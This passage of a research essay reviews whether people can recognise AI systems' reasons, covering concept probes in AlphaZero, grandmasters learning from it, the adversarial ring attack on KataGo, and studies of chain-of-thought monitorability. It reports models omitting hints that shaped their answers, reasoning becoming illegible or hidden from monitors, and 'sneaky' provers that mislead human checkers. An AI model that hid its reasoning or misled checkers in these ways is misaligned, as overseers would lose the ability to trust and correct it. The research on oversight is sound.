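points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw ½. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, but AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap that large, the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's chess network for human concepts. Researchers had already found such concepts in other networks, but those networks had learned from human data and did not outperform people. McGrath and colleagues argued in a 2021 version of the study that either fact might explain why people recognised the concepts. Neither explanation applies to AlphaZero, which learned without human data and plays better than people.

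AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to explore many possible continuations. It is superhuman when the two work together, but part of its advantage may come simply from looking ahead much more than people do. Schut and colleagues, who taught ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, likewise distinguish sheer computing power from knowledge that people lack.

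### Human concepts without human games

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saving copies of the network along the way. They trained probes to read chess concepts from every layer of each copy. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the formula that the conventional chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position.

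For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off in the remaining layers. Probes also did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so these concepts became readable through training, unlike the letters, which were already readable in the untrained AlexNet.

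The researchers also tested whether human concepts predict AlphaZero's own estimate *v* of who is winning. If *c* is a list of concept values for a position, they fitted

*v* ≈ tanh(*w*·*c* + *b*)

where *w* gives each concept's weight, *b* is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When *c* contained only the differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, the amount of material mattered first, while king safety and the mobility of the pieces gained weight later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, described a similar order after studying games between versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results.

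This connects the concepts to the network's output, which a probe alone does not do. The connection is still a correlation, since AlphaZero could be calculating something else that usually varies with the number of pieces.

Some concepts eventually became harder to read as AlphaZero improved. Its representation of threats first moved closer to Stockfish's definition and then further from it. Stockfish's score for material also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Olah's curve predicts a rise followed by a fall, and the versions compared here differ only in how long they trained. But Stockfish's definitions are formulas written by programmers, and a stronger player may simply have a better idea of what counts as a threat.

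When a probe's predictions don't match Stockfish's scores, the reason can be one that any chess player would understand. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe trained to predict Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network had apparently accounted for the capture, which Stockfish's formula leaves to its search.

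The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play depends on human concepts. When the researchers split the network's activity into factors without using labels, most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. They also trained the probes on positions from human games, where human concepts may fit best.

Some differences between AlphaZero and people may be arbitrary. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Of four separately trained AlphaZero networks, two gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and two gave the other reply at least 85%. If training runs of the same program can differ this much, a difference between the program and people does not necessarily mean that the program has found something people missed.

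### Do deeper layers drift away from people?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, were about 80% to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

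That inference confuses depth with capability. All the layers belong to one network with one playing strength. Testing the effect of capability would require comparing networks of different strengths at similar depths. The last layers also serve to choose a move. Once the network has used control of the centre to rank the moves, it may no longer keep that information in a form that a probe can read. The probe's accuracy could therefore fall with depth even if the network had based its choice entirely on human concepts.

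AlphaZero also provides a counterexample. Schut and colleagues could still detect strategic concepts with an accuracy of 0.92 at layer 19 and 0.90 at layer 23, near the end of the network. This shows that a strong program's late layers can keep human concepts, but not that stronger players keep them better, because the two studies used different networks and methods.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960. With one method, their accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers take this as evidence that the network memorises patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The network plays much worse at Chess960, so it probably does rely on familiar patterns. But the probes' accuracy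 could have fallen because they were trained only on ordinary positions. For several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 were even less accurate, perhaps because they had just 40 positions per concept.

The design of a network can make its features easier to recover without making it weaker. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that processes each of the board's 64 squares separately and adapts to how the pieces move. Using this design in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, raised its rating by more than 100 Elo points, enough to score about 64% against an otherwise equal opponent. The design also lets researchers trace the network's activity to particular squares. In one example, the part of the network that handles White's rook attends most to a black knight that cannot safely move. The paper reports features for familiar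 ideas such as forks and pins, and for less familiar patterns.

A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted human players' moves correctly 57.1% of the time, a record. The stronger program learned from games between engines, so this doesn't mean that it plays like a person. The results show that a better design can improve both strength and legibility, but they don't show that greater strength makes a network legible.

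### Finding ideas that people lack

McGrath and colleagues started with concepts that people already had, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ones, so they couldn't rely on human labels. The final version of their study is titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The right choice in such a position probably depends on something that AlphaZero learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had considered. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity at the same point in an inferior one, they looked for a list of weights *v* that solves

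minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

leaving aside the trivial answer in which every weight is zero. The result is a direction in the network's activity that is stronger throughout the preferred line. It works like a probe, with AlphaZero's own preferences in place of human labels, so on its own it too shows only a correlation.

Many of these candidates are useless. A direction may represent a concept that everyone knows, or it may fit only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each one could help another player. They found more positions where the same direction separated good lines from bad ones, and used them to train a student, which was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a student that, before training, agreed with the full version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on positions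 it had not seen. Students learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, but that is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people could never learn. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their requirement that the student initially agree little with its teacher, so many of the rejected candidates may be things that weaker versions already knew. Others may have been flukes. But some may be real concepts that are too complicated to pass on through examples, and these would matter most to someone trying to recognise AlphaZero's reasons. The study gives no way to estimate how many of these there were. The student also had the same kind of network and early training as its teacher, so even a concept that passed might be much harder for a person to learn.

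A further filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could rebuild a candidate *v*:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a candidate only if this was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

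The measure tests whether an idea shows up in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may understand an idea and still avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game. The overall difference between the two sets of games was also small. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

### What the grandmasters learned

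In one of the puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, and when Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, retreats it to e3. The bishop is then on the grandmaster's square, but with Black's pawn on h6. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are together worth only two thirds as much by the usual count. White is better after this because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

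Chess players know every part of this plan, from provoking a weakness to giving up material for a long-term advantage, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, White has a very different plan and prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two plans have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. People may therefore be able to partly learn a concept before anyone can name it.

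Each of the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
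| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The 2023 version of the study gives the last figure as 44%, or 7 of 16, but the gain is one puzzle either way. Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, made no progress on three and got worse on two, and such uneven results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is probably real, but it is less certain than the published standard error suggests.

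The larger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters. The AI students who learned a concept could be compared with others shown random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves without a concept to connect them. The grandmasters may have learned a more general lesson, such as to look for quiet moves that seem wrong. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but they think it is less likely with elite players because such players already search for these moves.

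Wentworth's version of convergence predicts that people could learn many unfamiliar concepts from a few examples. Consistent with this, four examples per concept seemed to help. But the filters had selected concepts that were easy to teach, and the players, who were among the best in the world, still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An ordinary chess player asked to approve AlphaZero's moves might have learned much less.

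### Explanations of an engine's moves

Most people who use a chess program lack access to its internal activity and to a set of puzzles to learn from, so they might ask a language model to explain the program's moves instead. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested such explanations. They took 100 positions from master games in which Stockfish 18, the strongest chess program, preferred one move to a weaker alternative, and had Stockfish continue play after each of the two moves.

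Press and Golubev gave a language model four boards that followed the better move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to propose properties that distinguish the two groups. Each property had to be written as a small program that returns true or false. They then tested each property on 24 new boards. Eight followed the better move, eight followed the weaker one, and eight came from lines that began with the better move but later lost the advantage. A property's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

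Eight language models averaged 7.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did worst, with 3.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with 17.3%. The models often picked irrelevant details. In one case, Fable 5 proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This was true of the good examples, but also of every board where White or Black had since lost the advantage.

These low scores mean that the explanations usually failed on nearly all of one group, not that the models were wrong about nearly every board. A property that is true of every board in the last group scores zero, however well it does on the other groups. A program that flipped a coin for each board would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right.

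Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a language model propose general chess properties and keeps those that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks properties that are useful in general and fit the boards at hand well. All eight models scored higher with BinProp, and Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest, 29.6%, so its original score did not come from a lack of useful chess concepts. BinProp also improved explanations of Go moves, raising Fable 5's score from 15.9% to 31.4%.

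Human experts saw much less difference. Fifteen titled chess players made 232 choices between explanations from the two methods, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the true preference could be close to even. When two of them judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. They may have valued other qualities, such as clarity. It may also be hard, even for an expert, to tell from reading an explanation whether it will hold up in other positions.

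Even an explanation with a perfect score might not describe why the engine chose the move. Press and Golubev say they do not test whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning, and BinProp never examines Stockfish's network. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second and picks the move that leads to the best numbers. "The opponent's king comes under pressure" may accurately describe where a good move leads even if nothing in Stockfish represents pressure on a king. In that case, the explanation could still teach a person to play better, but they could not use it to check how Stockfish reached its decision.

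### What Go players learned

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it even though it predicted that people would not, so this is another case of a model that represents something about people without deciding as they do.

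A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Ke Jie concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

The history of human play suggests that people had been making some progress towards that truth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares players' choices in 300 years of human games with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The two matched more and more often over time, and agreement rose steeply after such programs became public in 2017. The earlier rise supports the argument for convergence, because those players could not have copied a program that did not exist yet.

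Access to the programs also made people better players. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research which found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years and levelled off. Younger players improved more. The programs probably caused the improvement, because Korean players who had no access to them during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that players also made more novel moves after the programs arrived, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions.

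Better moves don't prove that players understand the program's reasons. A player can memorise an opening that a program recommends, and a move that is new to human Go may still be copied from a program. Players' improvement also levelled off while the programs were still more than 1,000 Elo points ahead. This may be because people learned only the ideas that were easiest to learn, or because they understand much of what the programs do but cannot calculate as far.

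### What Go programs missed

Superhuman programs can also make mistakes on things people find easy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not especially good at Go.

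The attacker's most effective trick depends on the basic rule that a group of stones dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. A reasonably good amateur can see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The trick is simple enough that a strong human player can learn it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

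Here people use a feature that the program evaluates wrongly. KataGo can judge whether ordinary groups are safe, so in almost any normal game it would seem to share the human concept of safety. Rings like these are rare in games between strong programs, so KataGo's training probably included few examples that contradicted whatever rule it had learned, as with other shortcuts. The whole position is visible to people, unlike an invisible change to a photograph.

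The flaw has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

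## Do the reasons that models write down stay readable?

A Go program plays its move without explaining it, but most leading language models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and has a fixed number of layers to compute each one. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. The language models that explained chess moves for Press and Golubev were explaining another program's choices, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought also uses it to reach its own answer.

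Written reasoning seemed to make it less important that people could recognise a model's internal features. To make a decision that took many steps, a model would have to reason in text, which a person could read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

The opportunity depends on whether people can read the text, whether the text gives the considerations that determined the answer, and whether the model needs to write to do the task. Any of these can be true without the others. A model may write a clear explanation that it made up after the fact, or it may rely on notes that nobody else can understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning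 the answer needed, and leaves to other tests whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

### Can people read it?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for reaching the right answer, whatever its written reasoning looks like. Korbak and colleagues warn that with more of this training, the reasoning could drift away from the human writing that the model first learned from. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an early case in 2025. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing the model readable examples, and the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. When DeepSeek rewarded the next model, R1, for keeping to one language, R1's performance fell slightly.

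In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose used a language model to grade the reasoning of 14 models. Many of those trained by reinforcement learning wrote meaningless passages before giving a readable answer, though Anthropic's Claude models did not. These passages were more common on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts probably helped it answer. But when the model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were correct about as often as the others. Some of the strange text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training.

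People also find ordinary reasoning text hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people questions about the timing of events, with answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. On a five-point scale for how easily people could follow each step, R1's own text scored 3.46 and summaries of it scored 4.54. Yet three of the four smaller models trained to answer such questions did best when trained on R1's text.

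A fourth kind of text, which an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts, scored highest (4.86) for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. No language model had written this text while working out an answer. People were rating how satisfying they found an explanation, and they had no way of knowing whether it gave the model's real reasons.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether reasoning gets harder to follow as models get better. They used about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, with two small language models as readers. They showed a reader the first 2% of the reasoning, then more and more of it, and recorded how often the reader could finish the problem correctly. They averaged the results over all these lengths to measure how useful the text is to a weaker reader.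 GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th of the 12 on this measure.

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, with a narrow margin of error, but the result depends heavily on one developer's models. When the 12 models are ranked by overall accuracy and by usefulness, the correlation is only −0.17, and it becomes +0.27 without GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS model. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate models, came first and third for usefulness. They write at much greater length, and length had a correlation of 0.68 with usefulness. A developer that trains its models to be brief may therefore make them harder to follow, however capable they are.

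When a small model judged whether mathematical solutions were right, its warnings were more reliable for models whose text had scored as more useful on this measure. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues allowed for length, probably because the small model lacked the facts it needed to check the reasoning. They did not test human readers.

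### Does it give the real reason?

The usual test is to give a model a reason for choosing an answer and check whether it writes that reason down. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but gave other reasons for their choice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

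At those rates, reading the text does little to rule out a bad reason. Suppose a hint determines 20% of a model's answers, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those. A reviewer who discards every answer whose reasoning mentions the hint keeps 95% of the answers, and the hint still determined 16% of the ones kept.

When Chen and colleagues gave a model more reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

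A professor's opinion is also easy to put into words, so the test cannot measure how often a model leaves out a reason that has no name. Even an honest model can only write down the features it can describe. There is no evidence, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 could have described what made it deny that 2+5=7 for some wordings and not others.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) is broader and more encouraging. It has 13 evaluations. Some plant a hint, some ask which of several known methods the model used to solve a problem, and others ask whether the model cheated. Another language model reads the reasoning and tries to tell. Its score is

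(share of real cases it catches) × (share of other cases it clears)

so a monitor that raises the alarm every time scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, scores rose at first and then changed little. But models were very hard to monitor on one test of whether they were telling users what they wanted to hear.

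Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, intervened on the text itself. They cut a model's reasoning short after *k* tokens, made it answer immediately, and compared *p*ₖ, the probability it then gave to its eventual answer, with *p*_T, the probability after all *T* tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

(1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

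where JS measures how different the two probabilities are. A model that has settled on its answer before it starts to write scores zero.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, one at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also tested whether the text was complete by removing the answer and checking whether a stronger model reached the same answer with and without the question. This measure fell on 17 tasks. For example, the model got better at rearranging grids of numbers while its written working shrank to a vague plan.

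A model can score close to zero on causal importance even though it used what it wrote, for example if it writes the right answer in its first sentence and spends the next page checking it. Yu and colleagues have better evidence that the text often went unused. On the tasks where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly, without any reasoning, worked about as well. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This suggests that written reasoning matters most on tasks that a model cannot do without it, and there will be fewer of these as models improve.

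### Can models do without it?

In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI tested the effect of scale directly by training a family of models that differed up to a hundredfold in the computation used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Each model received the same reinforcement learning and reasoned at various lengths. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. This is consistent with larger networks being able to do more of the work inside their layers. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

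OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, connects the ability to reason without writing to a standard measure of progress in pretraining. The measure is perplexity:

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens in a text it had not seen. If it gave every token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 8, as though it were always choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing, and so can models with certain changes to their architecture. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. They consider both abilities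 imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

The 2025 results may have looked better because models were then becoming more capable mainly by writing more, which gave overseers more to read. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason in writing. Perplexity has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so models are now also getting better at working without writing out their reasoning.

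GPT-6 Astra fits this account. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement in OpenAI's documentation that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that outside safety researchers also think it reasons less in visible text. A single model is weak evidence about perplexity, though, because Astra may differ from earlier models in other ways. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activity through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it has to write anything. The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded from the UK AI Security Institute's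 tests of leading models that many of the properties that let overseers rely on visible reasoning and other evidence are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model that reasons without writing down its steps may still use features that people would recognise. For example, it may multiply two numbers within its layers by following the same steps that a child would use on paper. But people could no longer read those features in the model's text, so they would have to recover them from the network's activity with probes and autoencoders, which written reasoning had seemed to make less necessary.

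### Training models to write for a reader

If models write badly because nobody rewards them for writing well, developers could change the reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether they are right. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

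Over several rounds, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though a small model, not people, had done the checking during training. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, so training a model to convince readers can mislead them if the model isn't also aiming for correct answers. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers alone, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as before. This is some of the most direct evidence that training for performance can make a model's reasons harder for people to judge.

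The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver never changes, so the system need not lose accuracy. The paper reports clearer solutions but has not yet tested them on people. It also suggests that the original tax may have had another cause, because Kirchner's provers had to write their solutions without reasoning first.

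A translated solution can show that an answer is right, but it shows why the solver chose that answer only if the translator is faithful. Other methods try to improve the reasoning itself. When Yu and colleagues added their two scores to the reward, the model's reasoning became more complete and had more influence on the answer, with no loss of accuracy. Training the model on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning also helped. So better performance did not require the decline they had measured, at least for small models on puzzles.

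Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for reasoning *R* and output *Y* is

*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

where *H* is uncertainty. It is high if someone who could have expected many different outputs knows which one to expect after reading the reasoning. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative, and it also helped with ordinary models. Nothing in the formula requires the reader to be human, however. A private code that perfectly predicted the output would score as well as plain English, so the method probably relies on the model already writing in a language that people know.

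### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes be sure of a conclusion without following the reasons for it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, they proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

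Every line of such a proof has an exact meaning, and the proof cannot leave out a step that it needs. By this section's standards, it is readable, complete and indispensable. But a person reading 1,000 characters a minute without a break would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it all, and understanding why a line is there is much harder than reading it.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The proof was controversial. William Thurston, a Fields Medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that this was because mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was right.

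They can still trust a result before they understand it, because a program checks the proof and they need to confirm only that the researchers gave the computer the right question. The proof by Heule and colleagues establishes that the colouring fails at 7,825, but it doesn't explain why it fails there. Anyone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can do without that explanation. A doctor who receives a diagnosis needs the reasons more, because no program can certify the diagnosis.

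## What follows for oversight that depends on recognising reasons?

Oversight by reasons includes a doctor checking why a model proposed a diagnosis, an auditor searching a model for features it should not use, and a developer rewarding a model for using the right ones. They have different amounts of time and cover different numbers of decisions, so they need features to be legible in different senses.

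### What each overseer has to recognise

The requirements are strictest when a specialist reviews a single decision. Tools must recover the feature that decided that case, and the specialist must already know the feature, because there is no time to learn it while the patient waits. The ophthalmologists who took 15 minutes of instruction could perhaps review a model that judged a patient's sex by the branching of the vessels, but their untrained colleagues could not, even if a tool highlighted the right vessels.

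An auditor can take weeks to learn what an odd feature means, so the features must be recoverable but need not be familiar. Some tests don't require looking inside the model. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for cues that mislead them. Suppose a classifier may be treating the word "luxury" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. The auditor checks whether it calls genuine reviews fake more often when they contain the word. But someone must first suspect the cue, and the data must include examples that contradict it, which are missing for the most persistent shortcuts.

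In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automate the search for features that a classifier may be using as shortcuts. They cut out the stretches of sound that best explain the classifier's decisions, have several audio models describe them, and have a language model look for recurring themes. They found, for example, that one classifier used laughter to detect applause. Like other searches that rely on language models, the method can find only features that the descriptions can express.

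Hubinger describes a game that Olah's team at OpenAI used to test its own auditing skills. One researcher plants a flaw in a network, such as classifying any picture that contains both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the flaw using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The game is a fair test of the tools, but a person thought of every planted flaw, so success would not show that auditors can find flaws that nobody could have described.

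Training that rewards good reasons may cover millions of decisions, too many for people to judge one by one. So developers have to specify the good reasons in advance, which limits those reasons to features that people already use or have learned. Developers also need an automatic tool that recovers the model's reasons and stays accurate while training pushes the model to score well on it.

### When the reviewer and the model disagree

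The example with faint features shows the position of a specialist who recognises only some of a model's reasons. The model combines one familiar feature with 100 faint ones and is right 92.1% of the time. The reviewer sees only the familiar feature and would be right 84.1% of the time alone. Let *s* be the familiar feature's evidence for the correct class, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The faint features together carry as much information, so their evidence *t* follows the same curve independently. Then

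the reviewer is right if *s* > 0
the model is right if *s* + *t* > 0

The model and the reviewer are both right in 81.5% of cases and both wrong in 5.2%. Only the model is right in 10.7%, and only the reviewer in 2.7%. They therefore disagree in about 13% of cases, and the model is right in four fifths of those.

A reviewer who overrides the model at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%, and one who always defers changes nothing. Overriding only when the familiar feature points strongly against the model doesn't help either, because the model has already counted that feature and the faint ones must have outweighed it. Even when the familiar feature points against the model twice as strongly as in an average case, the model is right 68% of the time. As long as the model weighs its evidence correctly, it is right at least half the time, however strongly the familiar feature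 points the other way.

In a similar case, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

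These disagreements were useful because they led the experts to recheck their work, and an expert can follow each step of a physics calculation. But the reviewer in the example will find the same thing each time they recheck the familiar feature. How far people should defer also depends on the model. On one of the physics problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas for five dimensions where the question needed four, and an expert would be right to overrule them.

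The faint features could be a shortcut, such as traces of the scanner at the hospital where the model was trained. At a second hospital that adopts the model, those traces may be unrelated to the diagnosis, or they may correlate with the opposite one.

| | Faint features still work | They tell the model nothing | They point the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
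| Reviewer's accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Cases where they disagree | 13% | 18% | 37% |
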